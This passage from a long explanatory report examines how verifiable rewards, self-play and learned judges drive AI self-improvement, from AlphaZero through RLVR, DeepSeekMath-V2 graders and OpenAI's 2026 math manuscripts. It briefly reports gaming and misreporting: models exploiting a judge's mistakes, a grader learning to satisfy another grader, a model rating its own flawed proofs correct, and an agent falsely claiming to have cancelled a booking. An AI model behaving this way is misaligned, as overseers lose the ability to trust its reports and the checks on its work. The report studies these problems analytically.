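Tseng and colleagues ruled out the network type and, by elimination, named self-play itself as a likely cause, since a player whose only opponent is equally strong and plays the same way may have little reason to explore. But the nine-round experiment added other opponents in 18% of the defender's games, and this did not fix the problem. Lack of variety also explains the blind spots better than it explains the flattening of the Elo curves, because a weakness that all the players share hardly affects their results against one another.

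More recent work has found errors in much smaller games. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp, then graded their moves with an exact solver. In Chomp, players take turns removing blocks of squares from a grid, and whoever must take the poisoned corner loses. The programs played no error-free games in 60 attempts at Connect Four and 60 on each of two rectangular Chomp boards. In Connect Four, they chose a best move 79% of the time.

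That seems to conflict with the near-perfect Connect Four players of Neumann and Gros. Grading may explain part of the difference, because the solver ranks a fast win above a slow one and so may count a slower win as an error. But grading cannot explain all of it, since the position in a sample game swung between won, drawn and lost.

When Kong and colleagues added the solver's preferred moves to the training signal, the program played all 60 games perfectly on the larger Chomp board and 34 of 60 on the smaller one. In Connect Four it improved but still never played a perfect game. The final result of each game had been a correct check, but it gave too little information about which moves were good.

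### A better player from the same learner

AlphaZero updated its network 700,000 times each for chess, shogi and Go. Silver and colleagues set the network's design, the search procedure, the loss, the 800 simulations per move and the schedule that reduced the size of the updates, and none of these changed during training. A network that gets better at chess cannot improve any of them. According to the textbook *Learning to Play*, a network trained on chess or shogi also cannot play Go well, although the same learning method works for all three.

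Each round of self-play gave the next one better proposals, but only people made learning more efficient. Wang and colleagues report that KataGo's changes to the method made it several orders of magnitude more efficient than earlier programs such as ELF OpenGo. One change was to have the network also predict which player would own each point on the board, so that it learned from a finished game about every part of the board as well as who had won.

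Checking whether a training method is better takes far more computation than checking whether a move is better. The rules score a finished game at once, but testing a new training method requires training a program with it and seeing how well the program plays. KataGo trained for 513 GPU-days (days of work by a single graphics processor) before it beat ELF OpenGo. A loop that tested training methods at that scale could try only a few that failed, even though the rules of Go would still decide every match perfectly.

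Small experiments can reduce the need for large ones if they predict their results. Jones found that in Hex, results on small boards predicted those on larger boards, and that the error fell exponentially as he included more board sizes. Training a network to perfect play on the nine-by-nine board took less than three hours on one graphics card. But Jones studied only how one method scales, not whether small boards can show which of several methods is best.

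### Games as evidence for the wider claim

AlphaZero gives little support to the strongest version of the claim, that self-improvement cannot compound without cheap verification, because nobody trained a comparable program with a slow or unreliable check. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* offers a theoretical argument, deriving a sufficient condition under which a system can expect to improve. The combined noise from producing and checking attempts must be small enough, given the size of each update. A loop that fails this condition may still improve. The paper also advises anyone whose training has stalled to strengthen the verifier rather than the generator. That advice fits board games poorly, because the rules already verified finished games perfectly, yet playing strength still leveled off. In Neumann and Gros's experiments, a larger network raised the plateau.

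The more modest claim that slower checks mean slower improvement fits much better. AlphaZero completed about 1,350 chess games a second. If a referee had needed one minute to decide each result, refereeing all 44 million games would have taken 84 years. The network could have learned the same things from those results, but training would have taken too long to be practical.

In board games, the gains from self-play are, if anything, narrower than the range of domains that can be checked automatically. Chess and Go are equally easy to score, but a network that mastered one gained no useful skill at the other. KataGo's failures show that gains may not even cover every position within one game. An automatic check makes training possible in a domain, but what a system learns is limited by its training material and its ability to generalize.

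Critics of the comparison with AI research argue that games have complete rules, a fixed goal and an undisputed result. Self-play also supplies an opponent of the right strength at every stage. Research has no such opponent, and its goals shift as researchers learn more. Some parts of research resemble games, including formal proofs and code with good tests, and developers have applied self-play to them by having language models set their own problems.

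AlphaZero also used the rules of the game to simulate moves, not only to verify results. Its search could calculate the exact position that would follow any move with very little computation, so it could examine the consequences of a choice before making it. A laboratory has no such rules for working out how a new model design will perform.

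## Training language models on answers that can be checked

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models by trial and error, similar to the method AlphaZero used. A language model has already learned to predict trillions of words of text, so its first attempts are better than random guesses. But while the rules of a game gave AlphaZero unlimited practice and a result each time, a language model needs a source of practice problems, each with an answer key, a set of tests or another automatic check.

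### How a problem trains a model

Suppose a model is asked to add up the multiples of 7 below 100. It writes eight solutions, each with a final answer in a marked place, and a program compares these answers with the correct one, 735. Two answers match, so those solutions get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0. Training then makes the model more likely to write solutions like the two that were rewarded and less likely to write solutions like the other six. The program checks only the final answer, so a solution that reaches 735 through two errors that cancel out gets the same reward as a sound one.

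The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the de facto choice for RLVR. Earlier methods trained a separate network to predict the reward. GRPO instead compares each solution with the others in its group, giving it an advantage:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

In the example, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right solution has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.43 = −0.58. A positive advantage makes a solution more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, with a bigger effect the further the advantage is from zero. The full method also limits how much one update can change the model.

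A correct solution has more influence when it is rarer. If one solution in 16 is right, its advantage is 3.9, but if 15 are right, each correct solution has an advantage of 0.26. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model therefore learns nothing from the hardest problems, although they are the ones that would extend its abilities.

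If a model solves a problem with probability q on each attempt, the chance that 16 attempts include both right and wrong answers is 1 − q¹⁶ − (1 − q)¹⁶. This is nearly 100% at q = 50%, but 15% at q = 1% and 1.6% at q = 0.1%. It is also 15% at q = 99%, so a problem becomes less useful for training as the model masters it. To keep improving, the model needs a steady supply of new problems at the edge of its ability.

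### DeepSeek-R1

The best-known public demonstration of this kind of training is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, using the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO and no worked solutions. It used fixed rules to reward the model for correct answers and, separately, for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. In 10,400 training steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers.

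The result, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. When the researchers took the most common of 16 answers to each problem, it scored 86.7%. Both figures are well above the average for human competitors. The model's answers also grew longer during training, and it began to recheck its steps and try other approaches, although the researchers did not directly reward any of this.

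DeepSeek concludes that the training mainly requires hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, rather than large-scale human annotation. But the base model had already learned from a large amount of mathematics and code, and from web pages that included answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledges that this earlier learning allowed the model to generate plausible solutions to select from during later training.

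The paper also contains some evidence that slower checks mean slower improvement. Software engineering tasks take so long to evaluate that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on them, and its final model, DeepSeek-R1, was not much better at them than the company's previous model. Slow checking may not be the only reason, since these tasks also differ from competition problems in other ways. DeepSeek also left mathematical proofs out of the training data because it was hard to determine whether they were correct.

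### New abilities or better odds?

A jump from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean that a model has learned to solve new kinds of problems, or that it now reliably solves problems it used to solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If training adds abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the base model cannot solve even in hundreds of attempts.

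Yue and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version with 128 attempts. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

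Training can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only A.

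A model given hundreds of attempts at a problem with a short numerical answer may get it right by guessing. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. The programming results showed the same pattern, and a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck.

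They also found that training a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, known as distillation, did extend the range of problems it could solve. This is consistent with the arithmetic of GRPO, since RLVR can only reinforce what the model has already produced, while a worked solution can contain an approach the model would never have tried.

In a later project called ProRL, however, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that prolonged training could widen the range of problems a model can solve, especially where the base model started out weak. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that training can widen or narrow this range. They trained two models of 12 and 14 billion parameters, mainly on mathematics, and allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Most often, single-attempt accuracy rose while the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts (pass@1024)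 fell, as in the earlier study. But on BoxNet, a task the base models rarely solved, training raised the larger model's single-attempt accuracy from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the larger model's strategies before and after training, using 16 answers from each version to each of 240 questions. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's answers to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used a faster binary search. The base model may still have been able to use such a strategy, but too rarely for it to appear in 16 attempts. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that making rare strategies more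 common can raise pass@k without adding new ones.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the parts of each answer that produced the gain. RLVR had raised their four-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. As the base model wrote an answer, they replaced its choice of token (a word or piece of a word) with the trained model's choice wherever the two differed. These replacements made up about 4% of the text but recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35%.

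These results suggest that the base model already had most of the skill it needed. But it could not find the right choices by itself. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the base model's own most likely token at the points of disagreement, most of the benefit beyond the opening word disappeared. Combining the two models also solved 67.5% of problems when given 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't have to come with a narrower range, although this method requires running both models at every step.

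Cai and colleagues more directly widened the range of problems a model could solve. In each of three rounds, they identified problems that the model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, gave it worked solutions to 20 of them, and continued with RLVR. Across five models, ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points from the base level, while their method raised it by 9.8. This gain took only a few worked solutions, but they came from a teacher rather than from the model's own training loop.

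Raising a model's success rate reduces the number of attempts it needs per correct answer. But a success rate cannot exceed 100%, so a self-improvement loop that only raises it on problems the base model can already sometimes solve eventually runs out of gains. The models in experiments by Yue and colleagues had plenty of room to improve. After training with each of six RLVR algorithms, single-attempt accuracy was still more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256, the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts.

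Greater reliability on long tasks can look like a new ability, so the practical achievements of 2026 may not rule out the view that training adds no abilities, though they seem hard to reconcile with it. Chen and colleagues cite one such achievement, Anthropic's report that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the company's merged code by May. If a task has 200 steps and each must succeed, a model that is 90% reliable per step will finish less than once in a billion attempts, while a model that is 99% reliable will finish 13% of the time. Testing the first model on the whole task, with any realistic number of attempts k, would not show that it could already do every step.

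Anthropic's figure also does not separate the effect of RLVR from the effects of better base models, distillation or better tools. The controlled experiments isolate RLVR's effect, but only in models of up to 32 billion parameters. The trained model that Zhang and colleagues studied in 2026 was far less accurate on AIME problems than DeepSeek-R1-Zero was in early 2025. The evidence that RLVR mostly improves the odds of a correct answer is therefore good for small models and much weaker for the largest ones.

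### Does more training keep helping?

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to the share of held-out problems that a model solves as training continues. Such a curve has the form

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, C is the computing used so far, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the amount of computing at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The paper reports that this shape fits more reliably than the power laws researchers use for the earlier stage of training on text.

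Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, B is 1, and each round of training uses compute equal to C_mid. The first four rounds then add 20, 6.7, 3.3 and 2 percentage points. The feedback factor rises from 0.33 to 0.5 and then 0.6, and continues towards one, as it did in Hex. But here the total gain cannot exceed 40 points, however many rounds follow.

Any measure that stops at 100% must flatten eventually, but the level at which it flattens, A, can change for the same model. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of R1-Zero's answers after 8,200 steps, accuracy jumped. A different mix of problems or a better base model may also raise A, so a flattening curve shows only the limit of one training setup.

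The curves also do not always reliably predict the results of further training. Cheng and colleagues tested an S-shaped curve and one in which each tenfold increase in computing adds the same number of points, and found that how well each predicted later performance depended on the training problems and the subject of the test. Chen and colleagues describe experiments by Lin in which a model's accuracy at programming rose and then collapsed within a single run, sometimes almost to zero, even though the reward came from a genuine automatic check. Penalizing the model for moving too far from its earlier versions did not prevent the collapse.

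### Models that write their own problems

A model that writes its own problems might avoid running out of useful ones. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a system in which one language model both proposes and solves programming puzzles. Each puzzle involves a program, an input and the resulting output, and the model has to work out one of the three from the others. It predicts the output, finds an input that produces a given output, or writes a program that fits a set of examples.

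The model proposes a puzzle by writing a program and an input. A Python interpreter runs the program to find the output, so the model doesn't have to work out the answer itself. The interpreter also rejects programs that fail and later checks the solver's answers. Running a program forwards can be much easier than working backwards from its output, just as multiplying two primes is easier than factoring their product.

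The proposer also has to find puzzles of useful difficulty. The solver tries each puzzle several times, and if it succeeds on a share r of its attempts, the proposer's reward is

- 0, if r = 0 or r = 1;
- 1 − r, otherwise.

The reward for a puzzle is zero if the solver always or never solves it, 0.5 if the solver succeeds half the time, and 0.875 if it succeeds once in eight attempts. The formula therefore gives the highest rewards to puzzles that the solver rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as rewarding moderate difficulty.

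The system used no outside problems, yet it beat earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected examples by an average of 1.8 points across mathematics and programming. Gains rose with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. This is encouraging for the idea of compounding, since better starting models gained more from the same process. But these are separate models that people trained at different sizes, so the results do not show that one round of the loop makes the next round's gain larger.

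R-Zero extends the idea to questions whose answers a computer cannot check by running code. A model called the Challenger writes questions, and a Solver answers each one several times. The system treats the most common answer as correct. It keeps only questions on which between 30% and 80% of the answers match the most common one, to exclude those that are too easy or too hard.

This check gets worse as the loop continues. In *Questioning the Questions* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, judged whether 200 questions from each of five rounds were valid. The valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth, and was 27.6% among the fifth-round questions that passed the filter. A likely reason is that answers disagree both when a question is hard and when it makes no sense, and voting does not separate the two cases. The paper also compares training on a set of 1,273 questions,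 766 of them valid, with training on a repaired version, and concludes that invalid questions contribute to the Solver's decline.

Some such systems keep improving for longer. *MM-Zero* (2026) applies self-generated training to models that handle images as well as text. An eight-billion-parameter model improved from 50.7% to 54.1% on visual mathematics over three rounds, and average accuracy was still rising when the experiment ended after five. However, five rounds are too few to show where the gains stop, and a language model graded the answers.

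In a systematic study, Chen and colleagues identify two conditions for this kind of self-play to last. The system must control which problems enter the training set, and its rewards must stay tied to something real. If either condition fails, self-play normally collapses. Absolute Zero has an advantage on both conditions because running a program shows what it outputs.

| System | Source of the problems | Source of the answers | What the check can miss |
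|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mostly people | Answer keys and tests | Faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| Absolute Zero | The model | A Python interpreter | Whether a puzzle is worth solving |
| R-Zero | The model | A vote among the model's answers | Invalid questions and shared mistakes |

### How closed is the loop?

Even Absolute Zero depends on people for its base model, the programming language, the three types of puzzle and the reward formula. Most RLVR depends on people for much more. DeepSeek's training set included 26,000 mathematics problems, from school exams to international olympiads, and 17,000 competition-style programming problems. For many of the programming problems, the original tests were not public, so DeepSeek had a language model write new ones. It then used people's correct submissions to remove faulty tests and their incorrect submissions to find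 tests that caught real errors. The finished tests ran automatically but depended on earlier work by thousands of programmers.

Other developers have used similar methods. Qwen3's developers used larger models to prepare answers and people to assess their accuracy, according to a 2026 review of open models' technical reports in the ana15 newsletter on Substack. Olmo 3's developers had another model generate problems with solutions and tests, and kept the sets in which the solution passed. To train models on longer programming tasks, one team started with 102 million public code changes from GitHub and selected those that developers had accepted and that included tests. The team then used other models to turn these into environments where an AI agent can edit and run the code.

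Checking can still be cheap despite this human work. If an environment costs $20,000 to build and a model makes a million attempts in it, the human work costs two cents per attempt. But the environment stops being useful once the model succeeds every time, and the next one must be harder. Each attempt can therefore be cheap to verify even though new checks are slow and expensive to create. Self-play in Go avoids this problem because the opponent automatically gets stronger as the player does.

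Some people in the industry already see the supply as a bottleneck. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for several leading developers, told Transformer that the work depends heavily on scarce human experts. For example, an environment that trains models to resist malicious instructions needs people skilled at attacking models. McIntyre warned that building environments too quickly would "just produce slop". His company sells this expertise, so he benefits from its scarcity, but he also has direct experience of the work.

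Researchers disagree about how much this would slow self-improvement. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expects AI systems to generate much of their own training material and to find ways of learning from far less data, as people do. He told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way". Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at GovAI, replies that much of what an AI researcher needs to learn isn't in any dataset, because it exists only as people's unwritten knowledge or depends on studies that nobody has run yet. He expects that even if companies recorded experts at work, they would first need months of recordings and then more time to learn how to use them.

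Absolute Zero supports Davidson's view for short programs, where a computer can produce a new problem and its answer in moments. It offers little support for his view of skills such as running a research team.

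## Checking work that has no answer key

Since 2025, several groups have built automatic checks for work that previously had none, such as medical advice and written proofs. If these checks are reliable enough, a self-improvement loop could extend to tasks that now depend on human judgment.

### A ranking of evaluators

Chen and colleagues sort evaluators into four levels. Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, are at the top because they accept no false result. Tests, compilers and benchmarks come next, since they are reliable but can miss errors. Judges are third because their competence is limited and a model can learn to exploit their mistakes. At the bottom is a model's assessment of its own work, based on signals such as its confidence or how often its answers agree. The lower levels are less reliable but cover more kinds of work, since a proof checker can handle only formal proofs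 while a model can assess its own work on any task.

Across the 1,250 papers they reviewed, Chen and colleagues found stronger demonstrated self-improvement where the evaluator ranked higher, which they call a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. AlphaEvolve and its predecessor FunSearch, for example, rely on evaluators from the top two levels. About three-quarters of the papers appeared in 2026, and one person corrected their automatic sorting. The work of the leading AI companies is visible only where they publish it.

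The pattern is also partly circular, as is the benchmark record behind Wei's law. A gain counts as demonstrated only if someone can measure it, and the tasks near the top of the ranking are the ones that can be measured well.

### Splitting quality into a checklist

One way to make a judge more reliable is to ask it easier questions. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, replaced the question "how good is this answer?" with a checklist, or rubric, for each prompt. A strong language model reads the prompt and a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 items, marking each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. Another model acts as the judge and decides which items a new answer satisfies. If item j has weight wⱼ, and cⱼ is 1 when the answer satisfies it and 0 when it does not, the reward is

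r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood over the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause complications. The rubric has two essential items (the formula and the safe dose), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall. The experiments weighted these categories at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 per item, so the total here is 5.3. Suppose an answer does the calculation with the patient's data and recommends 150, but does not mention why caution is needed. It satisfies items worth 3.4 out of 5.3 and gets a reward of 0.64, whereas a check of the final dose alone would give it full marks.

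In another version, which worked better overall, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues used this version to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO. They tested the model on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with scoring criteria written by physicians.

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
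|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

The middle row is the most relevant to work without an answer key. A rubric raised the score by about eight points even when the model writing it had no reference answer. Giving that model a reference answer added another four.

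Some of this gain may come from learning what the judge scores highly, because HealthBench also uses rubrics and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. But a separate science experiment suggests that the models learned more than that. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions with an answer key, rubric training gave accuracy up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than training with a judge that had no rubric.

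The pitfall items were of little use, since removing them left the HealthBench score unchanged. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that writing a good pitfall item requires foreseeing the mistakes a model will make, which often takes human expertise. This could be a bigger problem in a self-improvement loop, where the model's mistakes change from round to round.

Rubrics can also help where an answer key exists. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), one group found that combining rubric rewards for open-ended questions with automatic checks for questions with definite answers worked better than either alone. Another group used rubrics to penalize bad reasoning in mathematics that checking the final answer would have missed.

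### Judges that explain their scores

A simple judge reads an answer and gives it a score. Chen and colleagues cite an early study in which such judges agreed with people about 80% of the time, but favoured longer answers and gave different verdicts depending on the order of the answers. Newer judges write out their reasoning before giving a score. J1 and RM-R1, two 2025 projects that Gunjal and colleagues cite, train models to do this.

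Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, applied the approach to mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which proof checkers cannot read. Their company, DeepSeek, had left proofs out of R1's training. This time, mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatal errors. Shao and colleagues then trained a grader, which reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults and gives a score. They call it a verifier, but as a language model it is a judge. If the expert's score is s and the grader's is s′, the grader's reward is

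1 − |s′ − s|

The experts' scores therefore act as an answer key for grading, even though the proofs themselves have none.

A grader can earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaw. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate a sample of the grader's reports, and trained a second grader to judge whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. They then multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's rating. The second grader's average rating of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But the first grader was trained to earn high ratings from the second, so the rise may partly reflect learning to satisfy it.

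Next, Shao and colleagues trained a model to write proofs and assess them. The proof's score makes up 76% of the reward, and the accuracy of the self-assessment makes up 24%. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model describes its faults accurately, but nothing if the model rates it perfect. The researchers added the self-assessment score because the model tended to rate its proofs correct even when the separate grader easily found errors.

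As the writer improves, its remaining errors become harder to find, a problem Song and colleagues observed when larger models checked their own work. Shao and colleagues responded by using more computing for grading. In their system, the grader reads each new proof many times, and the second grader votes on every fault the first one reports. The proof gets the lower score if enough readings find a confirmed fault, and full marks if none do. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels completely replaced new labels from experts, and the two agreed well in spot checks.

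The method works because confirming a fault is easier than finding one. But, as in the debate over Wentworth's article, it cannot show that no faults are left. If the grader has an independent 5% chance of noticing an error on each reading, it has only about a 4% chance of missing that error in 64 readings. Extra readings do not help, though, if the error is in a step that the grader always misunderstands.

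Human experts, rather than the grader, marked the finished proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. These results took a lot of computing, with at least 64 candidate proofs per problem, 64 readings of each proof and up to 16 rounds of revision.

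This is good evidence that a learned judge can support large gains on work that has no answer key. It does not show that the gains compound, because Shao and colleagues do not report how much each round of training added. Competition problems are also easier to grade than most research, because they are short and known to have solutions.

### Programs that write verifiers

Many tasks end with a changed file or database, so a program can check the result, but someone has to write that program. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tries to automate this step with a set of instructions and reference material for a coding model. The model receives a task description and the starting state of the computer system, and writes a verifier that will later pass or fail other agents' attempts. The model doesn't see a correct solution or any attempts.

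Veritas gives the model a list of the evidence the verifier can examine, a library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance, law and airline service, and nine principles for writing a fair check. The model must also give more weight to the final state of the system than to an agent's account of it, because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking that is still in the database.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues compared the verifiers' decisions with those of the official verifiers for four benchmarks, after removing cases where the official verifier was clearly at fault. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and counted a missing decision as an error. If half the attempts were good and the verifier passed half of all attempts, a kappa of 0.79 would mean agreement on about 89% of attempts, and 0.47 about 73%.

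| Benchmark | Best of seven other coding tools | Veritas |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | 0.47 | 0.55 |

All these tools used the same model, GLM-5.2. The researchers developed Veritas on tasks from the first two benchmarks, so the lower scores on the other two are a better guide to how it would do on new kinds of work. The advantage also depended on the model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own coding tool did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks where they could compare the two.

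Most of the errors came from verifiers that were too strict. On Terminal-Bench, they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Rejecting good work is less dangerous for a self-improvement loop than accepting bad work, but a verifier that rejects the right solution to a task will reject it every time, so the loop may never learn that task.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues also used a loop to improve Veritas itself. They kept the edits from four of 32 rounds, choosing those that raised agreement with the official verdicts. The loop therefore depended on existing verifiers. They have not yet used the generated verifiers to train or improve an agent, so it is unclear whether a kappa of 0.5 or 0.8 is high enough for that.

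### Do gains spread to work that nobody checked?

New checks would matter less if training on mathematics and code made models better at everything else. A good way to test this would be to take two copies of the same model and train one only on problems with automatic checks. People would then compare essays or research plans from the two copies without knowing which copy wrote which.

Less direct evidence gives reason for doubt. According to Shao and colleagues, models that learned from final answers in mathematics still often wrote invalid proofs and accepted other proofs with obvious errors. This is discouraging for more distant skills, because proofs are so close to the original task. But Shao and colleagues do not compare these models with the same models before training, so the training may still have improved their proofs.

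The experiments by Gunjal and colleagues have better controls, because only the reward changed while the base model and training method stayed the same. Their GPQA-Diamond result shows that training on judged, open-ended answers can help a model with multiple-choice questions in the same subjects. The hopeful argument depends on transfer in the other direction, from checked work to judged work, and this result is also limited to science. They also cite General-Reasoner, a model trained on questions from fields including physics, finance and policy, which gained ten points on a broad multiple-choice test. That project brought automatic checks to more subjects, so its gain is not evidence that skills spread to unchecked ones.

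OpenAI made a bolder claim in July 2025, after an experimental model solved five of the six problems from that year's Mathematical Olympiad with written proofs. The company presented the result as progress in general methods for tasks that are hard to verify, and two of the researchers discussed with Scientific American how the ability to write complex proofs could help lead to human-level AI. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), one participant took the claim to cover only work that is difficult to verify but still verifiable. The participant wrote that OpenAI should start proving conjectures within months if the methods extended easily to research mathematics, and that there was no other obvious way to test the claim.

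In February 2026, OpenAI published attempted proofs for all ten research problems in First Proof, a challenge set by specialists. It noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the proofs were hard to verify without expert review. After that review, at least five looked correct, but experts rejected one that OpenAI had been confident about, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

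These results show progress on harder proofs, but not on work outside mathematics. They also don't show how the models learned. If OpenAI rewarded proofs that a grader approved, as DeepSeek did, its models succeeded because it had built a new check, not because skills learned on checked work carried over to unchecked work.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that a typical result took the equivalent of three hours of computing with ChatGPT Pro.

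According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean by late November. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, so a referee can know that the formal theorem is true without following the paper's argument line by line.

Translating a proof into Lean used to take experts a long time, but AI has made this much faster. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI's model spent 88 hours on its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Formalizing and verifying the solution took another 17 hours, about a fifth as long.

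Results without a formal proof still need people to check them. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematics manuscripts within a day of releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). A sign error in one had ruined a construction that the other two used. OpenAI revised another 14 and said it had found the problems in an internal audit (Fakti.bg, *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*). Lean would not have accepted an argument that depended on the wrong sign. Unchecked results are risky in a self-improvement loop because anything that builds on a false result may fail with it, as happened with these manuscripts.

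The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he told Scientific American that some proofs probably contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He worries most about the results that have no Lean version, which are the majority. Asking another model does not settle whether a proof is correct. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol about some of the results, and it called at least one of the high-profile ones "a serious hallucination". Without a formal proof or an expert review, a reader cannot tell whether the model that wrote the proof or the one that judged it was wrong.

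Even a Lean proof leaves several things unchecked. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) explains that a formal proof may rely on extra assumptions or contain a placeholder where a step is missing. Software can list these, but a person has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. For example, a formal theorem might apply only to objects with a certain combination of properties. If no such object exists, the theorem is true but empty, and Lean will accept its proof.

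A Lean proof also doesn't show whether an idea is new. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results on old open problems, all with Lean proofs. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, although OpenAI had initially said there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade.

Readability is another problem. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October texts "AI slop", and a colleague of the Information Age writer could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. A proof that nobody understands can still establish a theorem, but it gives mathematicians little they can use in other work.

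The release was so large that even deciding what to read was hard. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof.

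## What goes wrong when the check is imperfect
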